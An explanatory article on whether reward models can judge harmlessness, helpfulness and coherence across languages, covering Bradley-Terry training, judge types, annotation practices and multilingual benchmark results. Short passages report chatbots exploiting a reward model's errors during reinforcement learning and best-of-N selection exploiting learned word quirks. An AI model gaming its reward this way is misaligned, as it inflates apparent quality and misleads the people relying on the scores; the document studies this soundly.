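# Can reward models judge harmlessness, helpfulness and coherence in any language?

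## What is a reward model, and what would a generic judge have to do?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks answers to a prompt as a substitute for human judgment. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because people cannot read answers fast enough. Human annotators compare tens of thousands of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their verdicts. It can then pick the best of several drafts, filter poor text out of a dataset, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that adjusts a language model towards answers with high scores.

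According to *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), reward models are mainly trained and tested in English, although people all over the world use the resulting chatbots. Repeating this work in other languages costs money. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) points out that preference data for a new language in principle require fresh human judgments, which developers should ideally renew from time to time. This is why a generic judge, a single reward model that could score text in any language, is appealing. How difficult this is for the model depends on how it learned to score, what its annotators meant by "good", and what the developer does with the scores.

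### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one that a person chose ($y_c$) and one that the person rejected ($y_r$). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

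Such a pair records which answer won but gives no number for either. Most reward models get their numbers from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

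Training then adjusts the model to make the human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of the human choice, $P$, is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, $P$ would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69. In training, a pair's effect on the scores is proportional to $1-P$, which is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair, 0.27 for the correctly ordered one, and almost 0 for a pair that the model already separates correctly by 5 points.

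The gap between two scores therefore predicts how likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing the gaps with how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They limit this finding to data that resemble the training set. An answer in Turkish may well be too different from the training data of a model that has seen only English preferences.

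A single score means much less than the difference between two answers' scores on the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores in the example does not change the loss. More generally, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) state in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, that adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to a Bradley-Terry score gives an equivalent reward model. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Since the prompt's language is part of $x$, the loss does not make scores comparable between languages either. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem, at least in principle, by using ratings instead of pairs. Their annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4, and the model learned to predict the ratings by regression, minimising the squared error. A predicted 3 then refers to the annotators' scale whatever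 the prompt.

### Three ways to build one

A *classifier reward model*, which surveys often call "discriminative", outputs one number, or one number per quality, for a prompt and answer. The builder takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small new layer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from Meta, and gave the new layer a single output. The HelpSteer2 models have five outputs, which the last layer computes at the end of the answer. Any ability such a model has in Turkish comes mostly from pretraining, and it learns which answers to score highly from the preference data. Builders who train a multilingual model on English preferences hope that it will apply them in every language it can read.

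A *generative judge* keeps its next-word layer and gives its verdict in words. It can write a critique, or the developer can read a score from the probabilities of particular words, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. Some generative judges have been trained to judge, while others are ordinary chat models with a prompt that states the criteria. The second kind may not have been trained on a dedicated set of English preference pairs, but the feedback used to train the chat model still influences its verdicts.

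An *implicit reward model* is a by-product. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The method starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

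$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers by subtracting their scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss can train the language model directly. An answer's score then measures how much more probable the answer became through training. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, if training raised the log-probability of one answer from −48 to −40 and lowered that of another from −52 to −55, their scores are 0.8 and −0.3, and the gap of 1.1 means a predicted 75% chance that people prefer the first answer. In practice one leaves out $Z(x)$, which is hard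 to compute because it sums over every possible answer. The scores of an implicit reward model therefore also have an unknown offset for each prompt.

Gureja and colleagues tested models of all three kinds in 23 languages, and every one did worse there than in English.

### What annotators meant by helpful, harmless and coherent

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose not to define helpfulness or harmlessness for their crowdworkers, and largely let them use their own intuitions. On the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example into planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply. In effect, a fairly small group's taste defined the terms. The project recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later added some from Upwork,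 and when the researchers selected which workers to keep, about twenty people had produced about 80% of the data. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, while chance would give 50%.

The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets measure different qualities, which can conflict. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, while a thorough reply to a dangerous request is helpful but unsafe. Reward models that had learned mainly one of the qualities did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to prefer the wrong answer.

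Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, built this conflict into their method. Their annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics", and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the question is how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised reply ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the two rankings also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they had to give a single overall preference.

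Each of the two rankings was used to train a separate model. The *reward model* in the narrow sense scores helpfulness and is trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The *cost model* scores harm, and its loss has extra terms that use the safe and unsafe labels. These terms treat zero as the score of an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. An answer with a cost of 2 then has a predicted chance of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ of being more harmful than the borderline answer, and any answer below zero counts as safe. Plain Bradley-Terry training provides no such fixed point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the pairwise part of the loss still forces a higher cost on one of two perfectly harmless answers. That is true, but it has little effect on a yes-or-no decision as long as both costs stay below zero. It matters more in training, where the size of the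 cost counts.

The best source on coherence is HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 US-based annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Safety was marked separately as pass or fail. An answer gets full marks for helpfulness if it is completely in the spirit of the request, and for coherence if it is clear and self-consistent throughout and flows logically. Annotators could also tick boxes for repetitions and changes of style. The project removed non-English prompts, so Wang and colleagues never had to decide whether an answer in clumsy Thai, or a good answer in the wrong language, counts as coherent.

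Annotators found it hard to agree on coherence. Their Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was only 0.43 for coherence, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness after heavy filtering. This is probably partly because they saw so few incoherent answers, as the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4. A reward model trained on these data therefore has few examples of badly incoherent answers to learn from, and such answers are what one would expect from a language model writing in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training).

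*HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, warns that its ratings probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful.

### How one score hides the difference

Wang and colleagues needed a single number to train a chatbot on five ratings, so they used a "goodness" score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. These weights gave the best separation on RewardBench, an English test of reward models. The highest possible score is 7.6.

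Their annotation guidelines include an example that can be scored with the formula. A user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer is a long and mostly sensible list, rated 3, 3 and 4, which gives a score of 6.15. The other blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It is rated 1, 0 and 3, which gives a score of 2.0, and two thirds of that comes from its readability. Annotators also failed this answer on safety, but the formula has no term for safety.

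Now suppose the sensible list is in a language that the reward model processes poorly, so it scores coherence at 2 instead of 4. The total drops to 5.25. If the model had processed the text perfectly but deducted one point for a medical error, the total would be 5.35. These totals are so close that someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the advice is bad or the model misjudged the grammar.

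### Ranking, filtering and training

Developers put scores to three uses, and a model can be fit for one of them and unfit for another.

*Ranking* compares answers to one prompt. In best-of-N, a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order counts, so a prompt's unknown offset doesn't matter, and the natural test is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer higher. According to Wu and colleagues, a judge can carry this ability into another language only if it understands that language and answers that are good in one language are still good in translation. They consider the second assumption mild, but add that it can fail on culture-specific tasks. The model must also detect small differences. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when both answers in a pair score highly, and a capable chatbot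 will often produce such pairs.

*Filtering* passes or blocks an answer by comparing its pointwise score with a threshold. The judge has no rival answer to compare it with, so the threshold has to mean the same thing for every prompt and in every language. The acceptance rate, the share of answers that pass, should differ between two languages only if the answers differ in quality. Even in English, a judge's skill at filtering can differ from its skill at ranking. When Dai and colleagues trained a single cost model on data from all their rounds, it classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85.83% accuracy but ranked pairs by harm correctly only 70.44% of the time.

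*Training* is the most demanding use of a reward model. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever scores highly, including answers unlike any that an annotator has seen, so the scores have to be accurate even on answers very different from the preference data. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chatbot against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress was the chatbot exploiting one model's errors. A judge for every language would have to resist such exploitation in each of them, including those where it was trained on hardly any preference data.

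The size of the scores also matters in training. Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. They could not enforce this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost and added an adjustable safety margin. With a limit on the average, very low costs on some answers can offset high costs on harmful ones. When the training prompts are in many languages, the average covers all of them, so a cost model that underestimates harm in one language allows higher costs in the others. Later methods tighten the condition; one, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

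## How often do reward models pick the better answer outside English?

Ranking two answers to the same prompt is the least demanding of these uses and the one researchers have tested most in other languages. The usual test is M-RewardBench (Gureja et al., 2024). Reward models from that year lost an average of 3 to 8 points of pairwise accuracy outside English, depending on their type, and some lost far more. Several recent judges lose only about one point. However, M-RewardBench covers languages with plenty of text online, and a judge that is equally accurate in two languages can still give different verdicts on many of the same pairs.

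### The same pairs in 23 languages

M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 preference pairs. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to put the pairs into 23 languages, counting Chinese in its two scripts as two. After people reviewed the translations, the team removed prompts with several errors, prompts that only make sense in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon", and coding tasks that machine translation handles badly, such as those on Excel functions. This left 2,869 pairs per language, of which 1,430 test reasoning, 736 test safety and 703 test chat. Chinese and German have some extra pairs that test how well reward models judge translations.

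Every language has the same pairs, so if a model scores lower in Hindi than in Spanish, the cause is either the model or the translation.

Generative judges lost 3 points on average compared with English, and 6 at worst. Classifier reward models and implicit reward models both lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 at worst. But an average over 23 languages can hide a lot, as the accuracies of four of the models show (in %):

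| Model | Kind | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative judge | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | classifier | 66.9 | Portuguese, 75.2 | Hindi, 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | generative judge | 63.8 | French, 67.6 | Turkish, 59.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is about equally good in every language tested. Tülu 2.5, from the Allen Institute for AI, is usable in Portuguese, Spanish and German, where it picks the better answer 74 to 75% of the time, but in Hindi it scores 56%, barely better than chance. A developer who tested it only in the first three languages would not discover how poorly it does in Hindi.

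Size, rather than how they work, may explain why generative judges cope better with other languages. They included GPT-4 and models with 70 and 104 billion parameters, while most of the classifiers and implicit reward models had between 3 and 13 billion. Comparing URM with a prompted Llama 3.1 8B is fairer, because URM is a classifier built on that model. The prompted model's scores vary less between languages (by 8 points, against 16 for URM), but they are 12 points lower on average. Preference training added about 16 points in Dutch but nothing in Hebrew, the only language where URM did not do better (it scored 64.0% and the prompted model 64.1%).

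Gureja and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 for the amount of data available in each language, and found that reward models tend to be more accurate in languages with more data.

 The scale is a rough guide at best. Averaged over all 23 models in the results table, Indonesian and Romanian, both in class 3, reach about 68.6%, while Hindi and Persian, both in class 4, stay below 65%. Script seems to matter at least as much. The four lowest averages belong to Persian, Hebrew, Hindi and Greek, none of which uses the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. (The paper's text names Arabic as the hardest language, at 62.8%, but the table puts it at about 66%.)

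Every language in M-RewardBench except traditional Chinese is in class 3 or above. Its scores are therefore not evidence of how well reward models judge responses in Swahili or Amharic, where the losses are probably larger.

### How much of the gap comes from translation?

A bad translation may cause a reward model to rank the answers wrongly. To measure this effect, Gureja and colleagues translated the benchmark a second time with NLLB, an openly available translation model from Meta that generally does worse than Google Translate. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version.

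That effect is small compared with a loss of 8 or 13 points. But the generative judges lost only 3 points in total, so it is unclear how much of their loss is due to the judges themselves. Human translations might have raised the scores further, but the team did not test any.

To check whether the labels still held, the researchers asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to read a sample of pairs and choose the answer they preferred. Before the researchers refined the data, the speakers agreed with the original label on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Afterwards, they agreed on 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%, respectively.

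Most of the disagreements were over safety pairs where the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers counted these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety section is meant to test. Part of the improvement therefore comes from agreeing on what "better" means.

Translation errors can make benchmark results badly misleading, as they did with MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put from English into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, a strange result for a language with so much training data. Some of the translated questions were wrong. In one problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the price, but the German translation has "each additional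 glass". The program that read the models' answers was also written for English number formats, so it misread the French "2.000" (two thousand).

Reading French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Together, these changes shrank its gap with English from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. Weaker models kept a real gap in some languages. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model, solved 81.2% of the corrected problems in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English.

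If professional translators made such mistakes, Google Translate surely made some in M-RewardBench that the reviewers missed. Translation mistakes probably matter less in preference pairs than in maths problems, where one wrong word can change the answer. A clumsy phrase that affects both responses equally doesn't change which one is better.

### A benchmark that avoids wholesale translation

In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) object to machine-translating a whole preference dataset because mistranslations and stilted phrasing can influence the judge or even make the label wrong. They also point out that a translated English test contains no problems specific to other languages, such as an answer that switches to the wrong language halfway through.

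Their own benchmark has 4,981 preference pairs in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, in five categories that were each built differently. The chat pairs come from conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked in their own languages. Annotators with a background in linguistics or language teaching compiled the word lists for a category on rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order. The other three categories cover reasoning, safety and the mixing of languages. A sixth part, in 122 languages, tests whether scores are comparable, not how well models rank answers.

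*M-Prometheus* (2025), a paper on a family of open multilingual judges, describes MM-Eval as mostly native-speaker data, which overstates the native speakers' share. The chat and linguistics categories together make up only 18% of the pairs. The safety prompts went through Google Translate, GPT-4o translated the language-mixing prompts before native speakers revised them, and the reasoning questions come from MGSM. Son and colleagues do avoid translating everything by machine and trusting the old labels.

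The results differ from those of M-RewardBench. The best of the 12 models was a classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 with 74.6%. GPT-4o reached 69.9%, URM 69.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 51.0%, which is about chance. However, these totals are plain averages of the five categories, and Skywork leads GPT-4 only because of the safety category, where GPT-4 scored below chance. On the other four categories, GPT-4 averages 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%.

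### Why reasoning gets easier in low-resource languages

In most categories of MM-Eval, accuracy falls from English to languages with less text, but in the reasoning category it rises. Taken at face value, this would mean that reward models judge maths better in Swahili than in English.

The way Son and colleagues made the pairs probably explains this. For each question, they had the language model Qwen2.5-72B write 32 solutions in the question's language. They then randomly picked one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, leaving out questions that did not yield both. In English or Chinese, Qwen's wrong solutions are fluent and plausible, so the judge has to find the mistake. In a language that Qwen writes poorly, a wrong solution is more often obviously wrong. Son and colleagues believe this is what happened, but they did not test it, for example by translating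 the English solutions into Swahili and scoring the judges again.

If they are right, the reasoning scores can still be used to compare judges within a language. GPT-4 got 83.5% of all reasoning pairs right, GPT-4o 82.9%, Skywork 74.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.1%. The scores are a poor measure of how one judge's skill changes between languages, because the difficulty of the pairs changes too. M-RewardBench is better suited to that because it uses the same pairs in every language, but its text is translated and may not contain the kinds of mistakes that a chatbot makes when it writes directly in Hindi.

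The benchmark also inherits translation errors from the MGSM questions. A solution that correctly follows a mistranslated German question gives a different final answer from the official one, which belongs to the English original, so the benchmark can list that solution as "rejected". A judge that reads German well would lose a point for preferring it.

Son and colleagues tested whether scores on either benchmark predict how useful a reward model is. They had five reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters pick the best of 32 solutions to each problem in a multilingual set of competition maths. The models that ranked higher on MM-Eval tended to select better solutions ($R^2 = 0.848$, $p = 0.027$), while rankings on M-RewardBench had almost no relationship with the result. Five models are very few, and maths is also a large part of MM-Eval, so the finding may not extend to other tasks, such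 as picking the most helpful answer to a medical question.

### Scores since 2024

The judges and reward models scored above all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on M-RewardBench. In *CROCO*, a paper on multilingual preference training, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested the three judges they planned to use. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open generative model from Alibaba, averaged 90.8% across the 23 languages, 7 points more than GPT-4 Turbo. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier, averaged 88.2%, compared with 76.2% for URM, the best classifier in 2024, which is about the same size.

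The newer classifier, Skywork, still seems to vary more by language than Qwen3.6. Both models score between 90 and 92% in the six languages that Zhang and colleagues report separately (German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese). Given the overall averages, Skywork must average about 87.3% in the remaining languages and Qwen3.6 about 90.6%.

Recent models are not necessarily accurate. Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in 2025, reached only 78.9%. The difference affected the paper's own experiment, in which the judges compared a small chatbot before and after preference training. Qwen3.6 preferred the trained version in all seven languages tested. Magistral clearly preferred it in four, was almost evenly split in Italian, and preferred the untrained version in Danish and English. Language can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, since the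 judges also disagreed in English, but a team using only Magistral would have reached a different conclusion about its own method.

For the gap between English and other languages, the best current source is Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, who tested many generative judges on both versions of RewardBench and on MM-Eval. Their own judge, mR3, learned from data in 72 languages. A selection of their results (accuracy in %):

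| Judge | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench | Difference | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.51 | 88.04 | −3.53 | 80.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.46 | 89.72 | −1.26 | 84.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.05 | 90.30 | −1.25 | 85.01 |
| RM-R1-32B | 87.98 | 90.89 | −2.91 | 80.62 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.03 | 89.62 | −0.59 | 76.27 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.18 | 90.79 | −1.61 | 86.05 |

Several judges are now within a point or two of their English scores. The smallest model in the table has the largest gap.

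Differences this small need some caution because the English set still contains the hundred or so pairs that Gureja and colleagues removed. Papers also average the two tests differently. *M-Prometheus*, for example, gives each category equal weight in English but each pair equal weight in other languages, where reasoning makes up half of the pairs. This may be why Prometheus-8x7B, an older judge trained on English data, scores higher in the other languages (75.15%) than in English (74.06%) in the mR3 comparison.

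The highest score a judge can realistically reach is also below 100%. Native Hindi speakers agreed with 94.2% of the final labels in their sample, so a judge that matched their preferences perfectly would score about 94% in Hindi. RewardBench has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of its pairs.

The MM-Eval column is the best reason not to rely on M-RewardBench alone. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual has the smallest gap between English and other languages, and it scores about the same as mR3 on M-RewardBench but almost 10 points lower on MM-Eval.

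### Whether verdicts agree between languages

A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages and still choose different answers in each. Suppose it picks the better answer for 80% of pairs in English and 80% of the same pairs translated into Hindi. Its choices match on every pair if it makes the same mistakes in both languages, but on only 60% of pairs if it makes entirely different ones.

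Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that HelpSteer2's makers used for their annotators, can tell these cases apart. It compares the observed share of matching verdicts, $p_o$, with the share one would expect by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of pairs. Kappa is 1 if the mistakes are identical and $(0.60 - 0.68)/0.32 = -0.25$ if they are entirely different, although accuracy is 80% in both cases.

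Gureja and colleagues used kappa to measure how well each model's verdicts in other languages agreed with its English ones. No model agreed fully, and more accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% to 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts changed less between languages. Most of the changes were on chat pairs, which often have no objectively right answer.

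*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is the most extensive study of such agreement. It used five datasets of parallel text, covering 25 languages in all, on question answering, maths, translation, summarisation and dialogue. Five language models judged one answer at a time, either as correct or incorrect or with a grade from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct" or 5. Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater.

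They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual text. The values in their results table average even lower, at about 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

These numbers are less bad than they sound, because when nearly every verdict is "correct", chance agreement is so high that a few stray verdicts can push kappa close to zero. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers on the question-answering dataset, with a kappa of only 0.14. The kappa formula implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa on translation, 0.15, but it accepted only 54% of the answers there, and its verdicts matched about 58% of the time. Despite the similar kappas, GPT-3.5 is fairly dependable on these answers and Llama 3.3 is close to useless.

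A low kappa indicates that a judge makes mistakes on different questions in different languages. If some answers were just hard to judge, one would expect the same mistakes in every language. Fu and Liu also found that agreement with English verdicts was higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for Telugu or Arabic. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, was no more consistent than the others. A major limitation of the study is that it contains only correct answers, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect result.

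*When Languages Disagree* (2026) avoids some of this by reporting accuracy alongside Fleiss' kappa on six other parallel datasets. Before any extra training, its judge agreed across languages more on a set of difficult knowledge questions (kappa 0.55) than on a reading test (0.20), but it was less accurate on the knowledge questions (56.2% versus 62.5%). A judge can give the same wrong verdict in different languages, so its verdicts still need to be checked against people's.

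*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, summarises a study in which a language model agreed with people more when comparing two answers (average kappa 0.49) than when grading one (0.31). Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

### Judges that also look at images

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) built MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges that compare answers about images. It has more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. One part covers general questions about images, and the other covers charts. They tested 22 models, 7 of them proprietary.

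Accuracy again varied considerably between languages and was persistently low in Kazakh. The leading proprietary models were the most accurate and the most stable, but some of the optimised variants from the same companies did much worse. A developer who tests a company's flagship model and then deploys a cheaper variant could therefore lose much of the multilingual ability without noticing. Size was a poor guide to accuracy across all the models, although larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family were fairly consistently better judges than smaller ones. *Lost in Translation* also includes a separate multilingual training set of about 100,000 examples, and fine-tuning on it improved the open models.

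## Does a reward model trained on English preferences work in other languages?

Most of the classifiers in these tests were trained on English preferences, yet in most languages they ranked answers far better than chance. Thanks to this cross-lingual transfer, researchers have used English-trained reward models to improve chatbots in more than a dozen other languages without collecting new preferences. But English preferences may not be the best ones to train on. On a test labelled by Chinese annotators, a reward model trained on Chinese preferences beat every other model by 8 points or more.

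### Borrowing a reward model from another language

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each language, then used each one to improve language models in the other languages. For summarisation, they had human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For open-ended dialogue, they had preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. None of the data was machine-translated.

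The summarisation models all started from mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, so each could process text in the other languages. The team used the reward model's scores for best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring of 64 drafts per prompt, and for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked for summaries but not for dialogue. Judges compared the results with the same language model's output without a reward model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

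These are the win rates for best-of-64 summaries when the judge was PaLM-2-L, a large language model from Google (in %):

| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained in that language | English reward model | Reward model trained on machine-translated English ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
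| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 53.1 |

The English reward model did better than the native one in all five languages, and did so again when GPT-4 was the judge. It also beat the reward model trained on translated ratings in every language, by an average of 6 points. Using one English reward model for every language also avoids having to train a separate one for each.

Across all 30 combinations of two different languages, direct transfer had a much smaller advantage over translating the ratings first, 58.8% to 57.5%. About three quarters of that advantage comes from the English reward model. For the other five models, the two methods differed by less than half a point on average.

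Human raters judged only English and Spanish output, with 100 comparisons per combination for best-of-N and 250 for reinforcement learning. With best-of-N, they preferred the Spanish summaries chosen with the English reward model 67.4% of the time, about as often as those chosen with the Spanish one (69.0%). After reinforcement learning, the figures were 65.9% with the English reward model and 62.7% with the Spanish one. This is the best evidence from human raters that English preferences can be used in another language.

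The paper's headline figure, that people preferred the improved model in more than 70% of cases, comes from using a Spanish reward model to choose English dialogue, where the win rate was 71.4%. When an English reward model chose Spanish dialogue, people preferred the result only 52.0% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show an improvement with 100 comparisons. The same win rate was 65.0% with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 58.0% with GPT-4, so language model judges may overestimate the improvement, at least for dialogue.

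### Why a foreign reward model might do better

The English reward model's success with summaries is surprising because it was usually less accurate than the target-language model. Wu and colleagues tested how well each reward model could tell good summaries from bad ones on ratings held out from training. In German, the English model was right 62.2% of the time and the German model 71.0%. In Turkish, the figures were 66.5% and 73.2%. The English model was ahead only in Russian, by 0.6 points. Overall, the reward models' accuracy ranking barely predicted which would produce the best summaries (Kendall's tau was 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

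Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting. If the Spanish annotators happened to rate many summaries containing "en resumen" highly, a Spanish reward model may learn to reward that phrase, and at least one of 64 drafts will often contain it. An English reward model may have learned similar quirks, but for English phrases, which rarely appear in Spanish drafts. The English model would make more mistakes on ordinary summaries, but best-of-N would exploit those mistakes less.

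To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from the words in the text, ignoring their order. If such a "bag-of-words" model predicts the scores well, the reward model probably relies heavily on particular words. The predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.65$) when the reward model judged the language it was trained on and 63% when it judged another.

This difference of 0.02 supports the hypothesis only weakly. Word choice explains most of the variation in both cases. If the summarisation models were exploiting their reward models, those that had moved furthest from their starting point would be expected to do worse, but Wu and colleagues found no sign of this.

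Another possible explanation is that the English reward model learned from more data, about 14,000 rated summaries compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each of the others. The amount of data can't fully explain the result, because training on translated English ratings, which were just as numerous, worked less well. But translation errors may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra data.

In dialogue, the imbalance in training data was larger and probably mattered more, with about 22,000 English preference pairs and only 2,600 Russian ones. On Russian pairs, the English reward model reached 76.3% accuracy. The Russian one reached 64.4%, below the 71.1% from choosing by length alone. The test had only 135 pairs, but it suggests that training on a large English dataset can work better than training on a small one in the target language.

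Wu and colleagues could not predict which languages would transfer well to which. Neither the amount of text in pretraining nor any of 123 features of grammar and sound reliably explained the results. A reward model trained on English and German together did no better than one trained on English alone.

### English preferences against their own translations

The datasets in these experiments differed in size and style as well as language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept the content the same across languages by machine-translating 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. More than half of the pairs had labels from ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, rather than from people.

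They then trained one reward model per language on each of two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. The appendix adds Qwen2.5-7B. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy of the reward model trained on translated pairs in the test language, and the second is that of the English one (in %):

| Test language | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
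|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 81.0 / 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 75.8 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 68.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 69.6 / 70.7 |

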